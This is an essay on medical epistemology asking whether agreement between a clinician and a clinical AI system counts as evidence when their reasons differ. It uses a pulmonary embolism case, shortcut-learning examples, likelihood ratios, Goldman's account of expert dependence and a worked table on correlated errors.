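# Whether Agreement Between a Clinician and an AI System Is Evidence When Their Reasons Differ

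## What it means for a clinician and an AI to agree

A clinical AI system is a program that takes information about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommended treatment. Hospitals mostly use these systems alongside doctors, so a patient may get two judgements, the doctor's and the system's. Ethicists have written a lot about what a doctor should do when the two differ. Agreement seems to need less discussion, because people naturally feel surer of an answer that two sources have reached.

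Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that the usual proposals for handling disagreement all assume agreement is unproblematic, yet a doctor and an AI system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Some researchers call this false confirmation. It is not obvious whether a difference in reasons makes agreement stronger or weaker evidence. Two witnesses who noticed different things usually corroborate each other better than two who noticed the same thing. But if one of them had no good reason for her answer, her agreement adds very little support.

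### One patient and three versions of the same answer

A woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. She had a knee operation two weeks ago, and her right calf is swollen. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot, usually from a deep vein in the leg, that has lodged in an artery of the lung. An untreated embolism can kill, but the blood thinners that treat it can cause serious bleeding, and its symptoms fit many other illnesses.

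The doctor's two reasons are respectable. The current American guideline, which Creager (2026) wrote with a panel for ten professional societies, includes the Wells score, a points system for suspected embolism. Signs of a clot in the leg add 3 points, and surgery in the past four weeks adds 1.5. A total above 4 puts the patient in the "likely" group, and this woman scores 4.5 from those two facts alone.

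The hospital also runs an AI system, which outputs "pulmonary embolism likely" for her. The system could have produced that output in several ways.

In the **tracing version**, the system works from her electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and the gases in her blood, neither of which the doctor has used. A clot in the lung strains the right side of the heart, which alters the tracing. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Integration of ECG and Molecular Biomarkers in Pulmonary Embolism* (Uzelac and Stanković, 2026) reviews several programs that detect embolism this way, possibly from features that clinicians overlook.

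In the **note version**, the system processes the doctor's own admission note, and the words that produce its output are "suspected embolism".

In the **scanner version**, the system's output depends on a small mark in the corner of a chest X-ray that shows which machine took the picture. That machine is in the emergency department, where more patients have clots than on the ordinary wards, so the mark predicted clots in the training data.

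Something close to the scanner version has happened. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays. From the image alone, a model could identify the scanner almost perfectly. Their fracture detector scored 0.78 on ordinary test patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they chose test patients so that fractures were equally common across patient traits and hospital circumstances, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, the score fell to 0.52. A different group's fracture model stayed at 0.99 when they gave it a similar test with fewer variables to balance, so only some systems have this fault, and a good score on ordinary patients does not reveal it.

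The doctor reads the same words on the screen in all three versions. In the tracing version, she learns something new about her patient. In the note version, the words repeat her own suspicion. In the scanner version, she learns, in effect, that her patient is in the emergency department, which she already knew.

### How much a finding is worth

Measuring how much the doctor has learned requires a few terms from diagnostic statistics. The first is the *reference standard*, the best available determination of the truth, which is used to score everything else. For embolism it is CT angiography, a scan of the lung arteries after an injection of dye. Creager's panel treats a positive scan as definitive when the clinical picture and blood test already make a clot probable. But people have to read the scan, and *HUCSR-Net* (Velandia and Florez, 2026) notes that they do not always read it the same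 way.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom a test, or a doctor, correctly flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the test or doctor correctly clears. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* reports figures for doctors' own judgement of embolism, from a study of 2,477 emergency patients by Runyon and colleagues (2005). The doctors' sensitivity was 69% and their specificity 72%. (The reference standard there was medical records and follow-up over six weeks, which is weaker than a scan for everybody.)

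The *prior probability* is the chance of disease before the new finding. In Runyon's study it was 6%. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the finding by how many times more probable it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The doctors flagged 69% of patients with a clot and 28% of patients without one, so their suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The prior odds were 6 to 94, and multiplying the first number by 2.5 gives 15 to 94, or a probability of about 14%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged because it is equally common in patients with and without the disease.

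Single signs have likelihood ratios too, and these depend on the patients studied. Yoon, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning improves prediction of pulmonary thromboembolism*, studied 2,525 emergency patients who had a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) and then a CT scan. Of these, 22.7% had an embolism. Pain in one leg was present in 21.8% of the patients with an embolism and 9.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Recent surgery or immobilisation was present in 18.3% and 17.1% respectively, a ratio of about 1.1.

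Doctors had already decided to test and scan these patients, and recent surgery is one reason they do so. Surgery probably had most of its effect on which patients were counted, so the result doesn't show that surgery has nothing to do with clots.

The same holds for an AI's output. Its value to the doctor depends on its likelihood ratio given everything she has already taken into account. In the note version that ratio is 1, because once she has written "suspected embolism", the AI will give the same output whether or not there is a clot. In the scanner version it is also 1, or close to it, since the mark appears on the X-ray of every patient who goes through that machine. Only in the tracing version can it be much higher. Wysokinski, Meverden and colleagues (2024) built a network of this sort at the Mayo Clinic and described it in *Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis With a Machine Learning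 Model*. For the severe clots that strain the heart or block the main fork of the lung artery, Uzelac and Stanković give its sensitivity as 80.8% and its specificity as 64.7%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, much the same as that of a painful leg.

### What the systems take in

Different kinds of system invite different versions of the case, because they take in different things.

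An **image classifier** takes in pixels and is a neural network, a program whose internal numbers are adjusted in training until its outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures. Velandia and Florez built one for embolism from the CT scans of 86 patients in Bogotá, and the networks that process ECGs work in much the same way on a waveform. Such a system has no access to the knee operation or the calf, which helps make its opinion separate from the clinician's, but it can use anything in the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists hospital site, scanner manufacturer, chest drains and surgical skin markings among the features that medical classifiers have used, and adds that some usable cues are invisible to people. Features that predict the right answer in the training data without being signs of the disease are called shortcuts.

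A **risk score** turns a fixed list of facts into a number. Doctors can add up the Wells score by hand, while Yoon and colleagues trained a computer model on blood tests, vital signs, medical history and symptoms, including leg pain and recent surgery. If a doctor suspects embolism because of a patient's leg pain and then consults such a model, its result is partly based on the same leg pain. The Wells score even includes the doctor's own opinion, adding 3 points if she thinks embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. A patient with recent surgery and a normal leg has 1.5 points, and the doctor's opinion alone can raise the total to 4.5, which puts the patient in the "likely" group. The score then doesn't give the doctor independent support for her opinion.

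A **language model** takes in text, such as notes, letters and laboratory reports, and many now accept images as well. It produces text, including a justification if the user asks for one. Because clinical notes are full of clinicians' conclusions, language models are the systems most vulnerable to the note version. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that the wording of notes can reveal clinicians' decisions and inflate a model's apparent accuracy.

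### Agreement on the answer and agreement on the reasons

A clinician and an AI *agree*, in the sense used from here on, when they give the same diagnosis or recommendation, whatever their reasons. Agreement on reasons is separate, and either can occur without the other. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a doctor and a system that both accept that a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch and wait because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. In the case of the woman with the swollen calf, by contrast, the doctor and the system agree but for different reasons.

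Comparing reasons requires knowing them, and the reason someone gives for a judgement may not be the one that produced it. A *stated reason* is the ground that a clinician or an AI gives for a judgement. An *operative reason* is evidence that produced the judgement, such that changing the evidence would change the judgement. A doctor who diagnoses a clot may write "recent surgery, swollen calf" when she was in fact swayed by a clot she missed last month. If she would have made the same diagnosis with a normal calf, the swelling was not an operative reason.

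The same test applies to software. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), being able to recover the scanner's identity from a network's internal representation does not show that the network's predictions depend on it. To show dependence, one has to alter the suspected cue, keep the clinical content fixed, and see whether the output changes.

Language models' stated reasons seem to differ widely from the reasons that actually produce their answers, though the evidence needs careful reading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six models. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the lists of clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. When the same model answered the same question ten times, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average, depending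 on the model. The 8.8% may therefore reflect only how unstable the stated reasons are, and I would not take it as showing that the models reached their answers in different ways.

 

The more direct test is to remove the cited reasons. Bolla and colleagues deleted each cited concept from the question and asked again, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) blanked out one reasoning step at a time in three leading commercial models of 2025, and the answer changed for about 10% of steps. Neither figure proves that the remaining reasons had no effect on the answer. If the surgery and the calf would each have been enough for the doctor, removing either one would not change her diagnosis, even though she used both. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, avoid this problem by looking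 for minimal sets of features that are enough, on their own, to determine a model's output.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared ten models on real hospital cases and found a correlation of 0.85 between the scores for their diagnoses and the scores for their written reasoning. The study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, which seems too strong. The reasoning score measured how closely the text matched an expert panel's reasoning, so a model could reach the right diagnosis by a shortcut and still score well by producing the textbook justification afterwards.

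### Three senses of independence

People often say that an agreement counts for more when the two judgements are independent. The word covers three conditions:

- *Procedural independence*: each judgement was formed without sight of the other.
- *Informational independence*: the two judgements rest on different evidence about the patient.
- *Error independence*: given the patient's true condition, an error by one party makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely.

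The phrase about the true condition is needed because two good judges will often agree simply because both are often right. A high rate of agreement is therefore no sign of copying, and we should look instead at whether their mistakes coincide. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects a clot in 28 of 100 patients without one, as in Runyon's study, and the AI has the same rate of false alarms. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about roughly 8 patients. If the AI's output merely repeats the doctor's note, both will be wrong about all 28.

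A clinician and an AI can judge a case separately and still rely on the same evidence. Suppose a risk score runs in the background and neither party sees the other's answer. Both still treat a swollen calf as evidence, and if the swelling comes only from the knee operation, it misleads both. They can also rely on different evidence without judging separately. If the ECG result appears on the screen before the examination, the doctor may look for a swollen calf and judge one swollen that she would otherwise have called normal.

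Pozzi and colleagues suggest that a clinician and an AI count as independent sources if they track different indicators. That is right about their information, but their errors may still not be independent. In the tracing version, with each judgement made blind, the woman might instead have long-standing lung disease and a failing right heart, and no clot. That could produce a strain pattern on the tracing, lower her oxygen and swell her legs, so a single cause could lead both the AI and the doctor to wrongly diagnose a clot, each from different evidence. Both could also miss a real clot, because a small one may leave the ECG normal and give the doctor little to notice.

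Conversely, errors can be independent even when the evidence is shared. Suppose a doctor and an image classifier assess the same CT scan, on which the clot is plain. If the doctor errs only because of tiredness and the classifier only because of corrupted files, their errors are unrelated. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they show that shared evidence alone does not imply shared errors.

The scanner version shows that independence is not enough. The doctor and the system may work blind, use different inputs and make unrelated mistakes, but their agreement is still no evidence of a clot if the system would have given the same output without one. It is worse if doctors send the patients they are worried about to that machine, because the mark then reflects their own suspicion. Agreement is evidence when the AI's output is informative about this patient and its errors are not correlated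 with the doctor's.

None of this is visible on the screen, which shows "pulmonary embolism likely" in every version. The doctor needs to know how much those words should raise her confidence that the patient has a clot, when they should hardly raise it at all, and what she or her hospital could check to tell the difference.

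## Whether reasons matter once accuracy is known

A hospital might try to measure how well agreement between its doctors and an AI system predicts a clot without examining their reasons. It could run the system alongside the doctors for a year, scan every patient, and count how often the doctors were right, how often the system was right, and how often both were wrong about the same patient. From those counts it could work out how often patients have a clot when the doctor and the system both suspect one.

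According to the *reliability position*, only such counts matter. According to the *reasons position*, a match between two answers is not confirmation until somebody knows what each answer is based on, because the match may be a coincidence.

### The case for looking only at accuracy

People routinely judge instruments by their accuracy. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) describes two people whose thermometers have been equally reliable in the past but now show different temperatures, 68 and 72 degrees. Neither person has any ground for preferring their own. Kelly rejects the inference, which some philosophers draw, that equally good judges who disagree should always adopt a view midway between their own, but the comparison has some force for agreement. If both thermometers showed 68, we would want to know how accurate they were and whether something, such as sun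 on the wall, could have warmed them both, but it would make no sense to ask for their reasons.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a version of this view for medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the results of a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow, if the process that produces them is reliable. People can establish reliability by testing the software, checking that its results survive changes in the set-up, examining its record and drawing on expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma add that reliability alone does not settle how the doctor should act. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, is more sceptical about the demand for explanations. She argues that the demand is unclear and that most of its purposes, including justifying a system's outputs, can be served in other ways.

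Probability theory seems to support them. The strength of an agreement, like that of any other finding, is a likelihood ratio:

P(both suspect a clot | clot) ÷ P(both suspect a clot | no clot)

The vertical bar means "given that". The two parties' accuracy and the dependence between their errors determine both probabilities, so the parties' reasons don't enter the calculation. If two AI systems gave the same ratio, agreement with either one should raise the doctor's confidence by the same amount, even if one worked from heart tracings and nobody knew how the other worked.

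### The case for asking about the grounds

Support for the reasons position comes from cases where two people agree more or less by accident. In *What is (Dis)Agreement?*, Rowbottom imagines Annabel and Bruce, who are equally confident that a horse will win a race. Annabel has studied the horse's recent form, while Bruce has inside information that the race is fixed. Rowbottom calls this *superficial agreement*, meaning equal confidence based on different evidence, and suggests that it is less superficial the more their evidence overlaps.

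By that measure, the agreement in the tracing version of the embolism case is about as superficial as it can be, because the doctor and the system have no evidence in common. Yet this is the version where she learns the most from the system's output. Rowbottom is classifying agreements and doesn't claim that superficial ones are worthless, but a reader could easily infer that from the label.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, offers better support for the reasons position in a discussion of scientific models that make the same prediction. A person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working. In the same way, she argues, a fact about the world explains why several models agree on it only if the models are adequate for detecting that fact, and "not by mere luck". The scanner version fails this test. The woman may well have a clot, which would make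 the system's output correct, but the clot did not cause that output.

A long record of accuracy, however, is evidence against luck, because a system could be right about ten patients by chance but is very unlikely to be right about thousands of varied ones that way. The reasons position is too strong if it means that nobody may treat an agreement as evidence before learning how the system works, because that would rule out much sensible reliance on instruments. It is more plausible as a claim about what a doctor needs to know before she can apply the system's record to a particular agreement.

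### An expert who only echoes

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is right 70% of the time, so is every follower, and asking any one follower is as good as asking the guru. But once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more by hearing it from a follower.

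Goldman proves this with conditional probabilities. Call the experts X and Y, call the hypothesis H, and write X(H) for "X believes H". If you know only X's opinion, its strength is

P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H)

When you learn that Y agrees, you multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)

The top line is the chance that Y agrees with X when X is right, and the bottom line is the chance that Y agrees with X when X is wrong. Y's agreement adds support only if the top line is larger. A blind follower always agrees, so both are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

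In Runyon's figures for emergency doctors, 60 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The doctors suspect a clot in 41 of those 60 patients and in 263 of the other 940, so about 14% of the patients they suspect have one. If a system that processes their notes agrees with a random 80% of their suspicions, it agrees on about 33 patients with a clot and 210 without, which is again about 14%. If it instead agrees with 80% of their correct suspicions but only 40% of their mistaken ones, it agrees on about 33 patients with a clot and 105 without, and the proportion rises to 24%. This second system still depends heavily on the doctors' notes, but its agreement is evidence of a clot. Goldman's condition can therefore be met without full error independence.

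The formula contains no reasons, which seems to favour the reliability position, but the doctor still needs some ground for believing that the second ratio is above 1. For that, Goldman looks at how Y reached the opinion. Y may bypass X entirely, as when two witnesses see the same event or two scientists run separate experiments. Y may also start from X's opinion and test it by considering objections that X never thought of. A system that works from the heart tracing bypasses the doctor. A language model might process her note together with the blood results, and return "embolism unlikely" when the results point elsewhere. That would test her opinion, so a system that takes in the doctor's note does not necessarily just repeat her opinion.

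It seems unsafe for her to assume some independence until she learns otherwise. Goldman rejects a suggestion of this kind from the philosopher John Pollock because experts in the same field so often learn from the same people. The assumption looks no safer for medical AI, since many systems learn from records and labels that doctors wrote.

David Coady replied to Goldman in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow, so if a sensible person adopts all of a guru's opinions, that is some evidence that the guru deserves it. The point is fair where X's reliability is in doubt, and Goldman's formula can accommodate it, because a discerning follower agrees with X more often when X is right. But it has little relevance to the note version, because the software processes whatever note it receives and doesn't choose between good doctors and bad ones.

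Jennifer Lackey replies in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on someone else's word usually stay alert to signs that it is wrong, so their agreement keeps some of its value. This is probably true of most people, and it suggests that pure echoes are rarer among human experts than the guru story implies. But a program can be a pure echo and still express the borrowed opinion in fluent medical prose. Lackey's point therefore limits Goldman's argument as it applies to people, but it doesn't show that agreement in the note version has value.

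Requiring independence can also make us discount too much agreement. In the abstract of *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed observes that climate scientists probably do not reach their conclusions independently of one another's research. If only independent opinions counted, their consensus would be much weaker evidence than most of us suppose. Goldman's weaker condition mostly avoids this problem, because scientists who criticise one another's work will sometimes catch a mistake, which is enough to make their agreement informative.

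*The Wisdom of the Crowd*, the plan for a research project at Uppsala University, suggests that two people's beliefs are independent to the extent that they are not open to the same worries about reliability. The guru's followers add nothing because every worry about the guru is also a worry about them. A doctor would find this proposal easier to use because she can list the worries about her own suspicion. For example, the knee operation might have caused the swelling, but that casts no doubt on the heart tracing. Chronic lung disease could mislead both her and the AI system. To make such a list, however, she has to know roughly what each judgement is based on.

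### Whether a verdict replaces the evidence behind it

The reliability position also assumes that once we have a verdict and know how accurate it is, we can ignore the evidence that led to it. Philosophers call this *screening off*. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a pavement that is more likely to be slippery at night because a sprinkler runs then. Once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the time of day doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is slippery, so the sprinkler screens off the time of day.

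In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) asks whether a judgement screens off the evidence it was formed from, or the evidence screens off the judgement. The doctor has the evidence of the calf and the operation, and also the fact that a competent doctor, herself, suspects a clot. Counting all of this in full would count the same evidence twice. On the first view, once she has made her judgement, she should reason only from the fact that a competent doctor suspects a clot. On the second, her judgement adds nothing to the evidence she already has. The first view makes the reliability position look very strong, because everyone would have only the two verdicts and their track records to reason from.

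One of Weatherson's arguments that judgements don't screen evidence concerns Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for twelve hours. She knows that doctors this late in a shift tend to be too cautious. She concludes that a patient should probably have a certain dose of a drug, but that tests could still reveal a condition in which it would harm him. If her judgement replaced the evidence, she could reason that "probably" from a tired and overcautious doctor means closer to "almost certainly", and skip the tests. Weatherson says that this would be a horrible breach of good practice.

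It would be, but the example proves less than Weatherson needs. Helen should run the tests because the drug might do serious harm, and that reason could hold even if she ought to be more confident than she is. Weatherson himself makes much the same distinction between belief and action when he answers an opponent's example about a sleepy doctor.

His regress argument is harder to resist. Suppose the doctor's judgement replaces the evidence she based it on. The fact that she made the judgement is now new evidence, and she can form a second judgement from it. By the same rule, the second judgement replaces the first, a third replaces the second, and she ends up with no evidence at all. Anyone who wants to stop the process after the first judgement has to explain why it shouldn't stop one step earlier, at the evidence.

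How much the reasons matter once accuracy is known depends on who is asking. A manager reviewing thousands of past cases may have only verdicts and outcomes, so accuracy figures are probably the best guide. A doctor treating a patient with a swollen calf and a recent operation wants to know what the system's output adds to what she already knows, and an average over other doctors' patients may not answer that.

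The clinician is in a different position with the system's evidence, because she may have the heart tracing on her desk and be unable to see in it what the network detects. The output then gives her information that she can't get from the tracing herself. A cardiologist who could see everything in the tracing that the network responds to would learn nothing further from the output.

What an agreement supports depends on whether the two parties share the same evidence. In an example from *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, you study some complicated weather data and become fairly confident that next year will be unusually rainy. An expert then tells you that the data justify exactly that degree of confidence. It would be a mistake to become more confident of rain, since you have learned only that you read the data correctly.

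An example in Chen and Worsnip's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* seems to support the opposite conclusion. You and Sherlock Holmes examine the same murder scene, and he says the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis that the priest did it. Chen and Worsnip argue that his remark is evidence about what the evidence supports, and therefore some evidence that the priest is guilty. I think the two examples are compatible, because Holmes helps someone who was unsure what to make of the scene, whereas the weather expert is talking to someone whose confidence was already right.

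Suppose the doctor estimates a 14% chance of a clot from the calf and the operation, and a risk score based on the same two facts also gives 14%. She should be more confident in her estimate but not change it. If the tracing system returns a positive result, she has a new fact about the patient and should normally raise her estimate.

A defender of the reliability position can accept all of this by saying that the relevant accuracy is the system's accuracy among patients for whom the doctor already has this evidence. That seems right, but it concedes a lot, because someone has to find out which evidence the system shares with the doctor before choosing the right accuracy figure. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) goes further and proposes a new rule for revising beliefs, on which the same fact can justify different revisions depending on what made it true. The system's output of "pulmonary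 embolism likely" is such a fact. Ordinary probability theory can probably handle the doctor's case without a new rule, as long as she also treats the source of the output as uncertain.

### Evidence that removes a rival explanation

So far, different grounds have mattered mainly because they make it less likely that one party is echoing the other. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives a more positive account of why diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He wondered whether the pollen's unusual shape was responsible, but other pollens moved too. Another possible cause was some force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited a long series of such experiments as evidence that the movement came from within the liquid.

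Schupbach argues that each new experiment counted because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new result does this when we would expect it under the favoured hypothesis and expect its absence under the rival. The experiments were not independent in any of the usual senses, because they shared most of their set-up and a fault in one would often have been a fault in the next. Schupbach concludes that independence is the wrong measure of diversity in cases like this, and that the evidence need only differ in the respect that matters.

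He measures how well a hypothesis *h* explains a finding *e* as

[P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] ÷ [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

which runs from −1 to 1. As Harris sets out his conditions, the favoured hypothesis must score close to 1 for the new finding, and the rival must score close to 1 for the finding's absence. The finding is then certain to raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis, though the rise may be tiny.

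The scanner version shows why a small difference can be enough. Suppose the doctor has the woman's chest X-rayed again on a ward machine, which leaves no emergency-department mark. If the output is still "pulmonary embolism likely", the mark is no longer a good explanation of it, even though the patient, the lungs and the network are all the same and the repeat is hardly a second opinion by most standards. A second system with a completely different design would be much less useful if it had learned to rely on the same mark.

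Schupbach's account also explains how the doctor and the system can support each other *because* their reasons differ. The doctor's findings leave open a rival explanation, that the operation caused the swelling and a chest infection caused the breathlessness. If that were correct, the heart tracing would probably be normal, whereas a large clot would probably alter it. A positive result therefore counts against the rival explanation in a way that a second examination of the calf could not. However, medical findings rarely distinguish between explanations as sharply as Schupbach's conditions require. The Mayo network gives a positive result for about 35% of patients without a severe clot, so a positive result makes the rival explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nor does it count against chronic lung disease, which would explain both findings.

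Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks that philosophers have made far too much of agreement between sources. He criticizes the argument from conditional independence, which assumes that, if a claim is true, one procedure's result does not change the probability of another's. Hudson objects that a scientist could then raise the support for a claim to its limit by repeating an experiment with trivial changes and counting each repeat as a new source, which would make science too easy. He argues that near-identical procedures share features that have nothing to do with the truth of the claim, and that these features could produce the same result every time.

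The diagnosis is correct, but it also seems to answer the objection. If a shared feature can produce the result when the claim is false, the repeats are not independent in that case, and the calculation that raises the support doesn't apply. Fifty runs of the scanner version on one X-ray provide no more support than one. Hudson's argument does succeed against anyone who infers independence merely because two procedures ran separately, and people often talk about a doctor and an AI system that way.

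Knowing what might bias each party can also make their agreement more impressive. Lossau's talk abstract *The Significance of Agreement Despite Irrelevant Factors* points out that people take notice when conservatives and liberals agree, because their backgrounds would normally lead them to disagree. Their agreement suggests that evidence overcame the bias of at least one side, unless both are biased by something else they share, such as being rich.

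Suppose the doctor missed a clot last month and now tends to suspect them too readily, while the hospital has set the system's threshold high to save on scans. If she suspects a clot and the system flags one, her bias could explain her opinion, but the high threshold can't explain the flag. The flag therefore deserves more weight than it would if the hospital had set the threshold low.

### What reasons are evidence of

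No hospital knows how often patients exactly like this woman, judged on exactly these grounds, turn out to have a clot. If one did, the reasons behind the two judgements would add no further evidence, and to that extent the reliability position is right. But hospitals have only averages over many different patients, and the reasons are evidence about how well those averages apply to her.

The doctor's and the AI system's reasons are evidence about whether the two make the same errors. Cases in which both are wrong may be uncommon, so a hospital may need many patients to estimate precisely how often they occur. If the doctor knows that she and the system both rely on the swollen calf, she can predict that they will both tend to misjudge patients who are swollen after surgery. Her prediction could be wrong, because shared evidence does not guarantee shared errors, and a good count of errors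 should override it. But she can make the prediction before that count is available, and the hospital can use it to decide which patients to count separately.

Reasons also bear on whether a track record applies to a particular patient. Badgeley and colleagues' fracture detector had a genuine record on ordinary patients, but part of that record came from sorting patients by circumstances their doctors already knew. A doctor who relied on it would count those circumstances twice.

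The adjustment can also go the other way. If the doctor knows that the embolism network responds to strain on the heart, she can look for an older tracing. If the woman had a normal one a week before her knee operation, long-standing lung disease is a much less likely cause of the new pattern, and the network's positive result is stronger evidence in her case than its average record suggests.

Finally, one party's ground may undermine the other's. If Bruce is right that the race is fixed, the horse's recent form hardly matters, and Annabel's research gives his prediction little extra support. They still agree about the winner, but they have roughly one good reason between them instead of two. Different grounds do not have to conflict, however. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, even argue that two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence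 and both be rational.

The same thing can happen on a ward, with worse results. Suppose a doctor suspects a clot partly because the chest X-ray looks clear to her, which leaves the breathlessness unexplained. The system's output depends on a faint shadow at the edge of the lung, of a kind a clot can cause by cutting off the blood supply. The two conclusions match, but the X-ray can't both be clear and have a shadow on it. If there is no shadow, the system's output loses its basis. If there is one, the doctor loses one of her reasons, and pneumonia, which she had set aside because the X-ray looked clear, becomes a serious possibility again. Depending on how the shadow looks on a second reading, she might reasonably be less confident of a clot than before she consulted the system, even though it agreed with her.

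## Calculating how far an agreement should raise confidence

If a doctor and an AI system err independently, the doctor needs five numbers to calculate how much their agreement should raise her confidence: the prior probability of disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each. If their errors are related, she needs two more numbers. Depending on those two, the agreement can justify near certainty or no added confidence.

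In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a suspected embolism, 100 have a clot. The doctor's suspicion has a sensitivity of 80%, the AI's sensitivity is 85%, and both have a specificity of 90%. These round figures are invented, and are better for the doctor and the AI than the results of Runyon's study of doctors and the Mayo network, respectively. The doctor suspects a clot in 80 of the 100 patients who have one and in 90 of the 900 who don't, so 80 of her 170 suspicions, or 47%, are correct.

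### Two positive judgements

If the errors are independent, the AI performs as well among the doctor's 170 suspected cases as it does among everyone else. It flags 85% of the 80 patients with a clot (68 patients) and 10% of the 90 without one (9 patients). The doctor and the AI therefore both flag 77 patients, of whom 68 (88%) have a clot.

In symbols, let Se stand for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with 1 for the doctor and 2 for the AI. The joint likelihood ratio of two positive judgements is then

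(Se1 × Se2) ÷ [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)]

With these figures, the ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.01, or 68, which is the doctor's ratio of 8 multiplied by the AI's 8.5. The prior odds of 10 to 90 become 680 to 90, a probability of 88%, as before.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence when they combine medical tests, partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers don't usually report how one test's results depend on another's. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, however, the assumption is reasonable only if the tests detect different biological signs, as when one detects visible tissue damage and the other detects a microbe's genetic material. A doctor and a risk score that both respond to a swollen calf would not meet that condition.

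Dropping the assumption means adding a covariance term to the top and the bottom of the ratio:

(Se1 × Se2 + c1) ÷ [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + c0]

The term c1 is the share of patients with a clot whom both parties flag, minus the share we would expect both to flag if their errors were independent. The term c0 is the same difference among patients without a clot. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses the same calculation to combine a blood test and a faecal test for a sheep disease. A hospital can estimate c1 and c0 only from patients whom both parties have judged.

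Even without such data, the terms have limits, because two parties can't jointly flag more patients than either flags alone. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) sets out these limits for tests whose errors tend to coincide. The doctor detects 80% of clots, so c1 can be at most 0.80 − 0.68, or 0.12. She wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, so c0 can be at most 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.09. The table gives the results for four pairs of values.

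| How the errors are related | Both flag, of 100 with a clot | Both flag, of 900 without | Joint likelihood ratio | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (c1 = 0, c0 = 0) | 68 | 9 | 68 | 88% |
| Partly shared (c1 = 0.06, c0 = 0.03) | 74 | 36 | 18.5 | 67% |
| The AI flags everyone the doctor flags (c1 = 0.12, c0 = 0.09) | 80 | 90 | 8 | 47% |
| The AI flags all her false alarms but only 85% of her correct suspicions (c1 = 0, c0 = 0.09) | 68 | 90 | 6.8 | 43% |

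The correlations in the partly shared case are moderate, at about 0.42 among patients with a clot and 0.33 among the rest, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. But the AI agrees with 92.5% of the doctor's correct suspicions and 40% of her mistaken ones. The second ratio in Goldman's formula, which measures what the AI's agreement adds to her own opinion, is therefore 2.3 instead of 8.5.

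The fall from 88% to 67% comes entirely from c0, and c1 slightly offsets it. With c0 at 0.03 and no other dependence, the chance of a clot would be 65%. With c1 at 0.06 and no other dependence, it would be 89%, slightly higher than under full independence. Agreement on a positive finding is weak evidence mainly when the clinician and the AI system tend to raise false alarms on the same patients.

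When both parties say there is no clot, shared misses matter more. If their errors are independent, both clear 3 patients with a clot and 729 without, so a patient whom both have cleared has a 0.4% chance of a clot. In the partly shared case, both clear 9 and 756, and the chance is 1.2%. That is still lower than the 2.4% chance when the doctor alone has given an opinion.

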